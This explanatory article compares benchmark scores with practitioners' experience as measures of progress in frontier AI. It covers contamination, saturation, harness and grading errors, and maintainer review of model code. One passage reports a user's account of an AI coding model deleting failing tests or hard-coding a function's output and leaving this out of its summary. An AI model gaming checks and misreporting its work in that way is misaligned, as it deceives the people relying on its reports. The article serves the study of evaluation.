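# Benchmark scores and practitioner experience as measures of progress between frontier AI models

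## Two kinds of evidence about a new model

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models available at a given time. A handful of companies, known in the field as laboratories, build these models and release new ones every few months. Anyone who uses the models has a practical reason to know how much better a new one is than the last, and two kinds of evidence can help. The first is scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks. The second, which often conflicts with the first, is what practitioners say changed for them. Practitioners are people who use models for real work and judge them by the results.

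Version numbers are a poor measure of progress. A model generation is a group of models that share a main version number, such as Claude 3 or GPT-6, and the laboratory alone decides when to start a new one. Smaller releases follow within the generation, sometimes two at once. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents Astra as the company's frontier model for the hardest projects and Sol as its efficient model for everyday work. Users also add names of their own. Many of them used "Claude 3.6" for an October 2024 update that Anthropic had released under the existing name Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

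### Benchmarks and the terms around them

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a grading rule, so different models' scores can be compared. The search company Kagi runs a small one with 116 tasks. In one task, the model has to locate the black king from a line of chess notation; in another, it has to make a letter substitution on a French keyboard layout. GPQA, a better-known benchmark, consists of science questions that people with a doctorate in the field can mostly answer but other people cannot, even with half an hour on Google. In mid-2023, GPT-4 scored barely better than guessing on GPQA. OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, got about 70% right.

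Scores that climb this fast eventually approach the maximum. A benchmark is saturated when top models score so high that it no longer distinguishes between them. In *Are AI benchmarks doomed*, a conversation from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, one speaker recalls that it used to be "too easy to make a benchmark that started at zero". It now takes some ingenuity to find a benchmark that leaves models room to improve, and people who try sometimes misjudge how much room it leaves.

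Contamination, the presence of benchmark tasks or answers in a model's training data, can also produce a high score. *Do LLMs cheat on benchmarks* (Reiter, 2025) describes the simplest case, in which the model has seen the answers and "simply regurgitates them", so the score doesn't measure how well it solves new problems.

Many benchmarks use only verifiable tasks, whose results a program can check automatically, such as code that must pass tests. This keeps grading cheap and consistent. The benchmark Agents' Last Exam, whose launch the newsletter *AI #172* covered, extends this approach well beyond programming. More than 300 experts turned projects that people had already completed, in 55 occupations, into tasks with objective grading and no human judge. In most workplaces, however, a person judges the work. For example, a programmer submits finished work as a pull request, a proposed change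 to a software project. A maintainer then accepts (merges) or rejects it, and may reject code that passes every test.

Some benchmarks test agents, which are models that carry out a task over many steps, using tools and reacting to the results. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* notes that the autonomy and flexibility that make agents useful also make them harder to evaluate. An early mistake changes what the agent encounters afterwards, and two successful attempts may have little in common.

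An agent also needs a harness (or scaffold), the software around a model that gives it tools, instructions and memory. Osmani, in *Agent Harness Engineering*, argues that a decent model in a great harness will beat a great model in a bad one. If that is even roughly right, both an agent's score and a user's impression of it depend on the harness as well as the model. Elicitation is the broader term for trying to get a model's best performance through prompts, tools and computing time. Weak elicitation makes a good model look mediocre, and testing organisations can fall short on it as easily as people using the model at work.

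### What practitioners can report

Hands-on use is the most common kind of practitioner evidence and the hardest to check. Someone works with a model for a week and forms a view, and reviewers do the same in public and at length. Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that November that Anthropic's new top model would not be appreciably better than the older Claude Opus 5.5 for most purposes, and recommended it for tasks that were difficult, complex or long. A person whose tasks are all easy could use both models for a month, see no progress, and be right about their own work.

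Some practitioners keep private tests. The programmer Simon Willison asks new models to draw a pelican riding a bicycle, a benchmark that Willison (2026) calls "deeply unscientific". The test became so well known that people wondered whether laboratories were training models for it. Dylan Castillo checked by having seven models draw each combination of eight animals and six vehicles three times, then grading the 1,008 drawings with the help of two other models. The pelicans on bicycles looked no better than the rest. Other private tests are closer to paid work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) graded models on tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, using the same standards that apply to the staff.

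The two kinds of evidence overlap, since a private test with a score is a small benchmark. Such a test still counts as practitioner experience because its tasks come from the tester's own work and the tester has to decide which model to use.

The rest of the evidence comes from surveys and measured output. A survey asks many users the same questions, such as how many hours a model saves them each week, so its results include any errors users make in judging themselves. Measured output is a count, such as merged pull requests per programmer, and doesn't rely on users' opinions. However, more pull requests do not necessarily mean better software.

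### A complaint from a security company

By the end of 2024 many people thought that progress was slowing. Willison (2024) recommended an essay on this worry by Arvind Narayanan, Sayash Kapoor and Benedikt Ströbl. For years laboratories had improved their models by adding data, computing power and size, but nearly two years after GPT-4 none had produced another convincing leap. Attention was moving to reasoning models, which spend more computing time on a problem before answering. OpenAI's o-series (o1, o3-mini, o3) was the main example. These models changed some minds. *Is AI hitting a wall or moving faster than ever* withdraws its writer's earlier prediction that the next generation would disappoint, and concludes that progress is continuing and perhaps accelerating.

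Dean Valentine's experience suggested the opposite. In June 2024, Valentine and three friends started a company, ZeroPath, to build a tool that scans large codebases for security flaws. They hoped to replace much of the work of human penetration testers, whom companies pay to find ways into their systems. In *On Recent AI Model Progress*, Valentine (2025) reported what happened when the company put each new model into the product.

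ZeroPath saw a large improvement when it moved parts of its service from OpenAI's GPT-4o to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and its young internal benchmark immediately began to saturate. The tool made fewer basic mistakes and wrote better descriptions of flaws and better estimates of their severity. After that, Claude 3.6 brought a minor gain and Claude 3.7 a smaller one. No other release, including OpenAI's reasoning models, made a significant difference to the internal benchmark or to the number of new bugs the company's developers could find. Public benchmark scores kept rising throughout this period. The scanner improved a lot after August 2024, but Valentine attributes that to ordinary engineering.

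Valentine at first kept quiet, in case the problem was how the team had built its product. Then other founders of AI companies, working in different industries, described the same pattern, in which a new model was announced, scored well on benchmarks and proved mediocre when they tried it themselves. Valentine concluded in the post that the gains laboratories were publishing did not reflect "economic usefulness or generality". Romero (2025) recounts in *Even Optimists Say Recent AI Progress Feels Mostly Like Bullshit* that the post appeared first on the company's blog and then spread on the discussion forum LessWrong. It drew dozens of comments there, several from people who build or test models for a living.

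The post has limits as evidence. It gives no scores, the other founders' accounts are hearsay, and ZeroPath's task is unusual. The tool has to find its way around a code base too large for the model to take in at once, work out what the application's security is supposed to guarantee, and find where that guarantee fails. Valentine knew of no public benchmark that tested this. The existing ones used isolated blocks of code, or web applications of under a thousand lines with the challenge spelled out.

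### Cheating

The first explanation Valentine considers is that laboratories train on the test answers. They have strong reasons to, since scores attract investment and talent, and nobody has ever been convicted of fraud for it. In an early draft of the post, Valentine ruled out cheating as a complete explanation because some benchmarks keep their test questions secret. Valentine then looked for such benchmarks among those that OpenAI and Anthropic cited in their announcements, and found that nearly all had public test sets. The only exception Valentine could think of was ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles with a partly private test, and its organisers had published no result for Claude 3.7. Valentine guessed that cheating explained only part of the gap.

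A Google DeepMind employee replied that the company has several lines of defence against test data leaking into training data, but that leaks are hard to prevent because papers and blog posts quote benchmark questions without marking them as such. The employee therefore considered some contamination quite possible, though not deliberate. The employee did not work directly on the first and largest stage of training, but had looked into an allegation of contamination the year before, reading the internal documents on prevention and talking to the lead engineer. This is an employee vouching for their own company, and the account covers only one laboratory. The employee also volunteered that DeepMind does "hill climb on notable benchmarks", meaning that it repeatedly adjusts its models to raise particular scores. The employee thought this had probably led to some overfitting, in which scores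 rise by more than the underlying ability, especially on LMSys, a leaderboard where users vote for the better of two answers.

Another reader pointed to Kagi's benchmark. Kagi sells no frontier model of its own and says its questions are unpublished. In its table from late February 2025, the October 2024 version of Claude scored 43.5%, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 53.2%, and GPT-4.5, then OpenAI's newest large model, 69.4%. (Kagi has since rewritten the task set, so today's top score of 91.4% is not comparable with these.) A sceptic objected that laboratories might collect the questions from their own users' traffic. The reply was that they would get the questions without the answers, which would help very little. Leaked answers are therefore unlikely to explain gains like these.

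### Tests that do not track usefulness

Kagi's scores are weaker evidence against Valentine's second explanation, which is that the models really were getting better at tests but the tests no longer meant much. The post compares benchmarks with Raven's progressive matrices, a pattern-completion test of human intelligence. A person's score on that test helps predict their career and health because these are correlated in humans and because people do not spend their lives preparing for the test. Either condition may fail for a model. Valentine adds that most benchmarks resemble school exams, with puzzles that take a few hundred words to solve. They do not test for the weaknesses that matter in a job, above all poor memory over a long task. Valentine offered a bet that the first model to saturate Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions, would still be unemployable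 as a software engineer.

Kagi's table gives this some support. GPT-4o scored about five points higher in it than the October 2024 Claude, yet ZeroPath had seen its only large improvement when it switched from GPT-4o to Claude. The versions were not quite the same, so the comparison is loose, but anyone who chose by the table would have picked the wrong model for ZeroPath's product.

The DeepMind employee largely agreed with Valentine on this point, saying that benchmarks had once predicted usefulness reasonably well but now mostly did not. This was presumably because of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure when people aim at it. The employee made an exception for agent benchmarks, at least until they saturate. Valentine preferred something like Claude Plays Pokémon, a public demonstration in which Claude tries to finish a video game over many hours. Readers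 noted that Claude 3.7 had got much further in the game than earlier Claude models, but warned that the result depended heavily on the harness and on how much of the published walkthroughs the model had memorised.

A commenter who ran evaluations at OpenAI thought "narrow" was a fairer word than Valentine's. The commenter considered the evidence of large gains in mathematics and tightly specified programming overwhelming, and the public evidence for broad, loosely defined tasks weaker. It was still unclear how far the narrow gains would carry over.

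### Able models that do the wrong thing

The third explanation is that the models had the ability but did not apply it to what the user wanted. ZeroPath's customers are security engineers with far more alerts than they can handle. They want to hear about a flaw only if it affects a live service, preferably one that an attacker can reach from the internet. Valentine's team put this in the instructions, but the models followed it only sporadically. They kept flagging near misses and harmless database queries as dangerous, as if a curious programmer had pasted in some code and asked for comments. Valentine suspects that training for live conversation rewards sounding clever, and that pointing out a possible problem sounds cleverer than reporting that the code is fine. This is a small nuisance in a chat window, but the errors accumulate in a product that passes one model's output on to the next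 step. A commenter who used Claude 3.7 for programming described a cruder version of the problem, in which the model would delete failing tests, or replace a function with a constant to make it run faster, and leave this out of its summary.

Several readers suggested that the cause was elicitation instead. One wrote that the o-series models made poor agents without a specialised harness, and that METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, had found that they worked best with a substantially different one. Another reader, who did the same kind of security work and had seen the same pattern across releases, admitted that their team had not yet seriously adapted its prompts to the o-series and could not tell whether the models or the prompts were the problem. One commenter raised the possibility of saturation and asked what the percentages were. If Claude 3.5 had already come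 close to saturating ZeroPath's internal benchmark, later models had little room to show a gain on it, however capable they were. But saturation cannot account for the whole complaint, because the developers also found few additional bugs, and that experience does not depend on the benchmark.

Not all practitioners shared this view. An employee of a market research firm wrote that in about six months language models had gone from a subject for a one-hour staff training to something that could automate around half of the firm's work, for $50 per person per month. When asked what "automate" meant, the employee said it was mostly people finishing their tasks faster. In early 2025, users thus disagreed with each other as well as with benchmark results, and their opinions depended a good deal on what they needed a model to do.

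The disagreement still matters in late 2026 because a leading benchmark score does not yet show that a model can do a job. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard for an employee, including the two that ranked highest on Epoch AI's combined benchmark index.

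## How a benchmark score is produced and where it goes wrong

A score such as 80% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of programming ability, is produced in five steps. Somebody chooses the tasks, gives the model a prompt and a harness, lets it attempt each task, grades the results and averages the grades. Every step can introduce errors that raise or lower the score, so two honest testers can publish different numbers for the same model. SWE-bench Verified is a useful example because laboratories routinely quoted it in their announcements until OpenAI, which had created it, publicly abandoned it in February 2026.

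### Choosing the tasks

The tasks come from GitHub, a website where programmers store and discuss code. Each is based on a problem that someone reported in one of twelve open-source Python projects, and for which the project later merged a fix. The model gets the report and the code from before the fix, and has to write its own fix. The original SWE-bench of 2023 contained many vague or unfair tasks. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) recounts that the company had software engineers review 1,699 of them, three to a task, and kept 500.

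This selection limits what the score can measure. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) found that nearly half the tasks come from one project, the web framework Django. The reviewers estimated that an engineer who knew the code could finish about 90% of the tasks in under an hour, and that only three would take more than four hours. They kept a task only if the report was clear and a test could check the result, which excludes much of the vaguer work that programmers do.

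Other coding benchmarks have the same bias. *SLR-Eval* (2026) surveys 39 model releases from six laboratories in the year to October 2026. Of the 26 public coding benchmarks in those releases, 24 state the required behaviour in advance. A model can therefore score highly on those 24 without being any good at deciding what to build.

### Prompt, harness and limits

Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes how this independent tester runs the benchmark. The prompt contains the problem report, the available tools, a budget of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) and an instruction not to change the project's tests, because a model that sensibly renames something may fail if the grading tests use the old name. The model then acts, receives the result and acts again until it submits a fix or runs out of tokens. Epoch AI cuts off internet access and deletes the project's later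 history, which contains the human fix. It also leaves out 16 tasks that do not run reliably on its machines. In February 2026 it overhauled the harness, the computing environment and the token limits, and models scored significantly higher when retested.

A weak harness can lower a model's score by many points. Brand and Denain report that Claude 3.7 Sonnet went from 62.3% to 70.2% with a custom harness. DeepSeek's R1-0528 scored 33% with the tools Epoch AI used at the time and 57.6% with the harness DeepSeek used. Some models often failed tasks because they didn't call the tools correctly. Conversely, a harness tuned to one benchmark can raise a model's score above the performance users will see in their own software.

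Time limits also affect scores. Terminal-Bench is a benchmark on which agents carry out tasks by typing commands into a computer. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that more than half of the failed attempts on version 2.1 had run out of time. At the standard limit, GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher in OpenAI's own harness, Codex, than in the benchmark's simpler one. With up to 32 times as long, that gap closed, and the gap for the smaller GPT-5.4 mini shrank from 30 points to 5. Codex mostly made the models faster, which helps users who are waiting but is different from making the models able to solve more tasks.

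The computer's memory also affects the score. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) compares runs of the same Claude model in the same harness on Terminal-Bench 2.0 under six levels of hardware limits. The score was 6 points higher with no limits than with the strictest ones. Raising the limits to about three times the specified resources prevented crashes but hardly changed the score, because most of the crashed attempts would have failed anyway. Beyond that point, the model could use methods that had exceeded the earlier limits, such as installing large software packages. The effect on SWE-bench was smaller, about 1.5 points for five times the memory. Anthropic advises readers to be sceptical of leads under 3 points on agent benchmarks unless the testers document and match their setups.

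Terminal-Bench's maintainers have since adopted this way of setting limits. In Terminal-Bench 4.0, released in August 2026, every task has an eight-hour limit, which frontier models rarely reach. Most of the remaining errors are refusals and outputs that exceed the permitted length.

All of these are problems of elicitation, and the score alone can't tell a reader whether the model or the setup was at fault.

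### Attempts

Models choose their words partly at random, so the same model may solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. The usual score, pass@1, estimates the share of tasks a model solves in one attempt. Pass@k counts a task as solved if at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k only if all of them do. If a model solves a task 60% of the time, its pass@3 on that task is 94% and its pass^3 is 22%. A user who can check several answers and keep a correct one will therefore succeed more often than the pass@1 rate, but pass@k overstates what a user gets from asking once.

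Chance can change a score enough to affect comparisons between models. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified tasks from three models in two harnesses. A single-run score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they picked. Even at a temperature of zero, the setting with the least randomness, the standard deviation between runs exceeded 1.5 points. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites a calculation that it takes about 9 runs to detect a 2-point gain and about 36 to detect a 1-point gain. Halving the gain quadruples the runs needed because random error shrinks with the square root of the number of runs.

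### Grading

SWE-bench grades each fix with two groups of tests that the model isn't given. The first group failed on the old code and should now pass. The second group passed before and should still pass, and is there to check that the fix hasn't broken anything else. The model gets credit only if every test passes.

Faulty tests can raise or lower a score. They lower it when they fail correct work over a requirement missing from the instructions, and raise it when they check so little of the required behaviour that incomplete work passes. Buchanan and colleagues audited all 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, which had already gone through human review and automated checks, and found problems in 28. In one, the model had to speed up a database query, and the grading program failed any solution that changed even one byte of the database file, though the instructions did not forbid this. Twelve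 of the 28 tasks had broken since release because software packages and web pages they relied on had changed.

The repairs raised some scores and lowered others, by up to 12 points, but the ranking of the 19 agents hardly changed, and none moved more than three places. Five tasks accounted for most of the change in scores. At most 15% of attempts had passed them before the repair, and over half did afterwards, because the tests had often rejected valid solutions. Faulty tasks therefore undermine the claim that a model can do 80% of something more than the claim that it is better than a much weaker model, though they can still distort comparisons between models with similar scores.

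Even good tests leave out some of what matters to a project. METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) examines this gap. When no program can check the work, as with a legal memo, testers often have another model grade it, so the score also depends on that model's judgement.

### Averaging and sampling error

The final step is to average the grades. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats a benchmark's tasks as a random sample from a much larger pool of similar tasks. The score then estimates how the model would do on the whole pool, and its standard error measures how far off that estimate is likely to be. For tasks that a model either passes or fails, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the score and n is the number of tasks. A score of 80% on 500 tasks has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2/500), or about 1.8 percentage points. The 95%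 confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, from about 76.5% to 83.5%.

Suppose a rival scores 82%. If the two results are independent, the standard error of the difference is about 2.5 points, so the rival would need a lead of roughly 5 points before chance became an unlikely explanation. Miller recommends comparing the two models task by task, which is more precise. The same tasks tend to be hard for different models, and tasks that both solve or both fail don't help show which model is better. A two-point lead on 500 tasks is a net difference of ten tasks. If the rival alone solved 35 tasks and the first model alone solved 25, the standard error is about 1.5 points and the lead could easily be luck. If those counts were 15 and 5, the standard error would be about 0.9 points and the lead would probably reflect a real difference. Model announcements usually give only the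 averages, so readers can't make this calculation. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026) notes that releases do not give confidence intervals for benchmark gains either.

The simple formula can also understate the error. Related questions, such as several about the same passage, carry less information than the same number of unrelated ones. On one reading test, Miller found that allowing for this tripled the standard error. SWE-bench Verified may well have the same problem, since nearly half its tasks come from Django. Repeating the benchmark reduces the error from the model's randomness, but only adding tasks can reduce the error from which tasks the benchmark happens to include. Adding tasks doesn't correct for contamination or bad tests.

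### Contamination and training for the test

The code and discussions behind SWE-bench Verified were public long before the benchmark existed, and half of the problem reports date from 2020 or earlier. Any model trained on public code was probably trained on some of the answers. OpenAI first noticed this in GPT-5.2, which solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a setting called "edit_only", which the problem report did not clearly specify. The model's written reasoning referred to Django adding a setting of that name around version 4.1.

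OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three other models about every task, for up to 15 turns each. All three (GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview) reproduced the human fix or exact details of the problem report for at least some tasks. In one example, Gemini did so given only the task's identification number. GPT-5 had the answers and could have revealed them in its questions, but a separate model checked the strongest cases for hints. The experiment shows that the models had seen some of the tasks, but not how many points this added to their scores.

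A laboratory can also raise a score without showing the model any test questions. Microsoft's *What AI benchmarks are not telling you* (2026) argues that developers study what makes benchmark tasks hard and train their models on similar tasks. A SWE-bench task, for example, consists of a written problem report, a well-known project and a set of tests to pass. The model does improve at such tasks, but it may improve less at adding a feature to a company's private software. The article offers no measurements, but its argument is consistent with a Google DeepMind employee's admission that the company adjusts its models to raise particular scores.

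Training on a benchmark's answers and training on its format both lead to overfitting. New tasks in the same format are a reasonable check for memorised answers, since a model that relied on memory should do worse on them. They detect training on the format poorly, because that training also helps with the new tasks.

### Saturation and selective reporting

Some well-known benchmarks are now saturated. Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks*, a set of leaderboards from a company that sells expert-written tasks and data for training models, lists five models at exactly 100% on a 2025 mathematics competition. On the hardest part of GPQA, only 1.6 points separate the top five models it lists. That part has 198 questions, so a score of 95% has a standard error of about 1.5 points, and the order of those five models means little. Terminal-Bench now removes a task once every model in the latest generation solves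 it in all five attempts.

Laboratories also decide which results to publish. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes cases in which models scored lower in independent tests than in their developers' own. Critics accused Meta in 2025 of using special versions of its Llama 4 model to climb leaderboards, and possibly of training on test data, which Meta disputed. Even without tampering, choosing the best run can inflate a score. If the standard deviation between runs is 1.5 points, publishing the best of five runs adds about 1.7 points on average.

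### The end of SWE-bench Verified

Scores on SWE-bench Verified rose quickly at first, from between 23% and 33% for GPT-4o, depending on the harness, to 77.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025. Then progress seemed to stall. The best published score rose from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before February 2026, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tasks were responsible for the slowdown.

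OpenAI examined 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them. The most common fault, in 35.5% of the tasks, was a test that accepted only one way of writing the solution. For example, one test tried to load a function called "get_annotation", a name that appears nowhere in the problem report, so a working solution that used another name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things that the report did not mention. For example, one task described a single mathematical bug, but its tests came from a pull request that had fixed three bugs.

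The 59.4% applies only to the hard tasks OpenAI selected, so it amounts to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the full 500. That is still well above the 5% to 10% Brand and Denain estimated the year before, after examining 40 tasks that none of the five leading entries could solve. OpenAI concluded that gains on the benchmark increasingly reflected how much of it a model had seen in training. It stopped reporting the score and urged other developers to do the same. OpenAI had a competitive reason to want the benchmark abandoned, since Anthropic's models had led on it for most of its history. But one of the contaminated models was OpenAI's own, and it published its examples, which anyone can check.

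A later score is hard to reconcile with the idea of a stall. If the faulty tasks, about 82 in all, were impossible, a model that solved every other task would score about 84%. In November 2026, Mercor listed Claude Opus 5.5 at 98.2%, so it must have passed at least 73 of the faulty tasks. The model may have memorized the original fixes or become good at predicting what a project's maintainers would have written, or OpenAI's reviewers may have been too quick to call tasks impossible.

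### The replacement

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, which has longer and more varied tasks. The next day, a programmer posted *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an audit of 100 randomly chosen tasks. Many of the tests were too lenient. One task required that users be able to register with an invitation and no email address, but both tests supplied an email address. Another task's test had its logic backwards, so only an incorrect solution could pass.

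OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best score on a coding benchmark's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and that about 30% of the tasks were broken. An automated filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents investigated these, with a researcher making the final decision, and found 200 broken. Five engineers also reviewed each task, and this review found 249 broken. Some tests were too strict or checked too little, and some instructions were misleading or left out requirements. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a task whose instructions called for one space where the hidden test expected two.

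These figures imply that faults were inflating scores as well as depressing them. If 249 tasks were broken, only 66% were sound, so a model that scored 80.3% must have gained at least 14 points from broken tasks. By the agents' lower count of broken tasks, it must have gained at least 8. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation and did not name a replacement.

The choice of benchmark had already changed at least one ranking. The Decoder reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its coding index in June 2026 because some models had copied solutions from the projects' stored history. After the firm replaced it with a different test, GPT-5.5 in the Codex harness rose from 65 to 76 points on the index and overtook Claude Opus 4.8 in Anthropic's harness. GPT-5.5 had scored only 31 on SWE-Bench Pro, so OpenAI had an interest in discrediting this benchmark too, though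 the independent audit makes that less of a concern.

### A held-out version of GDPval

Mercor has tried to measure overfitting directly by writing new tasks for existing benchmarks. One of them is GDPval, OpenAI's collection of professional tasks from 44 occupations. In September 2026, Mercor listed these five models:

| Model | Public tasks | Mercor's new tasks | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
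| Fable 5 | 78.6% | 65.3% | 13.3 |
| Opus 5 | 85.6% | 62.9% | 22.7 |
| Grok 4.6 | 86.0% | 61.8% | 24.2 |
| Opus 4.8 | 84.5% | 58.9% | 25.6 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 85.2% | 57.8% | 27.4 |

Fable 5 had the lowest score on the public tasks and the highest on the new ones, while Grok 4.6 fell from first to third. Overfitting to the public tasks would produce this pattern if it affected Fable 5 less than the other four models.

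The same leaderboards include an extended SWE-bench Verified, which adds 50 new tasks to the 500 old ones. Fable 5's score falls from 95.9% on the original version to 78.7% on the extended one. The lower score appears to cover only the new tasks, because the average over all 550 would still be about 87% if the model failed every new one.

Harder tasks could explain the general drop. Mercor does not seem to match its new tasks to the old ones in difficulty. On its extended version of Humanity's Last Exam, Opus 5 scores higher on the new questions (61.0%) than on the originals (52.0%), and overfitting can hardly explain that difference. The grader may also differ between the old and new tasks. Mercor's *Benchmarking methodology* says that Mercor runs each public GDPval task four times and has a Google model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, grade the results. The document describes no separate procedure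 for the new tasks.

Fable 5 lost less than the others, which is harder to explain by difficulty alone but might be due to chance. Its 3.5-point lead over Grok 4.6 on the 132 new tasks in the set by November is well within sampling error. Its 7.4-point deficit on the 213 public tasks is harder to attribute to chance. Between the public and new tasks, Fable 5 gained 10.9 points relative to Grok 4.6, with a standard error of up to about 7 points if the two models' results are independent. Partial credit and a task-by-task comparison would probably reduce that error, but Mercor's leaderboard does not give the data. The list also seems to include only the five best models on the new tasks, so any model that fell further is missing.

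Mercor has a commercial interest in the result. It sells more than 50,000 tasks for training models, and Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Agents* says these come from the same network of experts who build its benchmarks. Evidence that public benchmarks are no longer useful helps that business. A laboratory that had bought these tasks might also do better on Mercor's new ones because its model had been trained on similar ones, and this would look like an absence of overfitting.

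Running older models on both sets would help separate these explanations. A model whose training ended before OpenAI published GDPval in late 2025 can't have overfitted to it. If such a model also lost around 20 points, the new tasks would be harder or the grading stricter. If it lost much less, overfitting would better explain the newer models' drop.

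## Whether work that passes a test is acceptable work

A benchmark can have sound tasks, fair limits and no contamination and still overstate how useful a model is, because passing its tests is easier than satisfying the person who asked for the work. Measuring the difference requires judging the same work by both standards, as METR did for code in a March 2026 study.

### Code that a maintainer would merge

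METR recruited four active maintainers from three of the twelve projects behind SWE-bench Verified: two from scikit-learn, one from Sphinx and one from pytest. These three projects supply 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. The maintainers reviewed 296 pull requests from five models, released between mid-2024 (the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet) and September 2025 (Claude Sonnet 4.5). Of these, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests and 31 had failed. METR asked the maintainers to judge each pull request as they would in real life, and did not tell them whether a person or a model had written it.

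Because reviewers are inconsistent, METR set a baseline by giving the same maintainers 47 of the original human fixes. The projects had once merged all 47, but the maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR then divided every model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a rate of 34% would become 50%.

The maintainers' acceptance rates, adjusted for their own inconsistency, averaged 24 percentage points below the benchmark scores, with a standard error of 2.7 points. Even with this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests. Without it, the gap was 35 points.

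Some of the gap could come from maintainers being fussy, since a change is either merged or not. They rejected about a third of the human fixes, yet rated the average human fix as 90% of the way to being mergeable. METR tried a laxer standard, counting any change that a maintainer considered more than 80% of the way there. The models' scores were still only about half their benchmark scores.

The maintainers also recorded why they rejected a change. Some changes passed the tests without fixing the reported problem. Others fixed it but broke something else, or worked but were badly written, such as being long-winded or ignoring the project's conventions. The mix of reasons differed between models, so someone relying on the tests would have picked a different release as the largest improvement than the maintainers would. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, the number of tasks with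 passing tests rose from 51 to 60 out of 95, but the maintainers accepted hardly any more of the work, because much of the newly passing work was poorly written. Between Opus 4 and Sonnet 4.5, only three more tasks passed, and the main change was better code. GPT-5 passed on 61 tasks, about as many as either of those two models, but its code quality was substantially worse.

Tests can also reject good work, but that was rare in this sample. The 31 changes that failed covered 27 tasks, and the maintainers would have accepted a failed change on just one of those tasks. OpenAI's audit of the same benchmark found far more unfair tests, but OpenAI had chosen tasks because its o3 model kept failing them, and unfair tests would be most common among such tasks.

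METR's study provides good evidence of a gap between benchmark scores and acceptance by maintainers, but little evidence that the gap was widening. Acceptance rose about 10 points a year more slowly than the benchmark score, with a standard error of 5.5 points, so the difference could well be chance. It shrinks to 4 points, with a standard error of 12, if the comparison includes only models that were the best available when they came out. In scikit-learn the trend ran the other way.

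METR also does not claim that the agents were incapable of writing mergeable code. Each agent had one attempt, whereas a human programmer reads the maintainer's comments and revises. METR expects that better prompting would remove many of the complaints about style, which would mean that part of the gap comes from how the agents were prompted. The maintainers may have recognised some of the human fixes, which would have made the models look worse by comparison. But METR told the maintainers to overlook missing tests, a common reason to send a change back, and this favoured the models.

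METR had run a smaller comparison of test-based and human grading in 2025, with one model, 18 tasks and its own staff as reviewers. The human versions of those tasks changed more than 500 lines on average, compared with about 17 in the later study, so the results are not directly comparable.

In October 2026 Cognition, a company that makes coding agents, launched FrontierCode 2.0, a benchmark that grades a change on whether a maintainer would merge it. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists the new model first with 49.1%, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 (45.5%), GPT-6 Astra (42.8%), Gemini 4 Carbon (41.1%) and Fable 5.1 (32.4%). Mercor lists Opus 5.5 at 98.2% on SWE-bench Verified, more than 50 points above its FrontierCode score. FrontierCode's tasks are different and may be harder, so the gap doesn't mean that maintainers would refuse half of the model's passing code. But the FrontierCode scores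 do show that a benchmark with a stricter standard can still separate models that SWE-bench Verified no longer can.

### Three benchmarks for other professional work

Most professional work comes without tests, so a benchmark's makers have to decide what counts as good enough. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) compares three attempts to do this, including OpenAI's GDPval. The other two are Mercor's APEX-Agents, which covers investment banking, management consulting and corporate law, and the Remote Labor Index, from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, which covers freelance projects that mostly produce visual or audio work.

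| | GDPval | APEX-Agents | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 1,320 (220 public) | 480 (all public) | 240 (10 public) |
| Source | Experts wrote them | Experts wrote them, then made them harder for models | Projects that freelancers had already completed |
| Average human time | 7 hours | 2 hours | 29 hours |
| Grading | Experts compare the result with a professional's | A model checks the result against a list of facts | Experts compare the result with a professional's |
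| Material supplied | Only what the task needs | Much more than the task needs | Only what the task needs |
| Best score, February 2026 | 74% | 30% | 4% |

All three benchmarks aim to measure economically useful work, but their best scores in the same month ranged from 4% to 74%. Most of this range must come from differences in the tasks and grading rather than the models, since Claude Opus 4.6 had the top score on both APEX-Agents and the Remote Labor Index.

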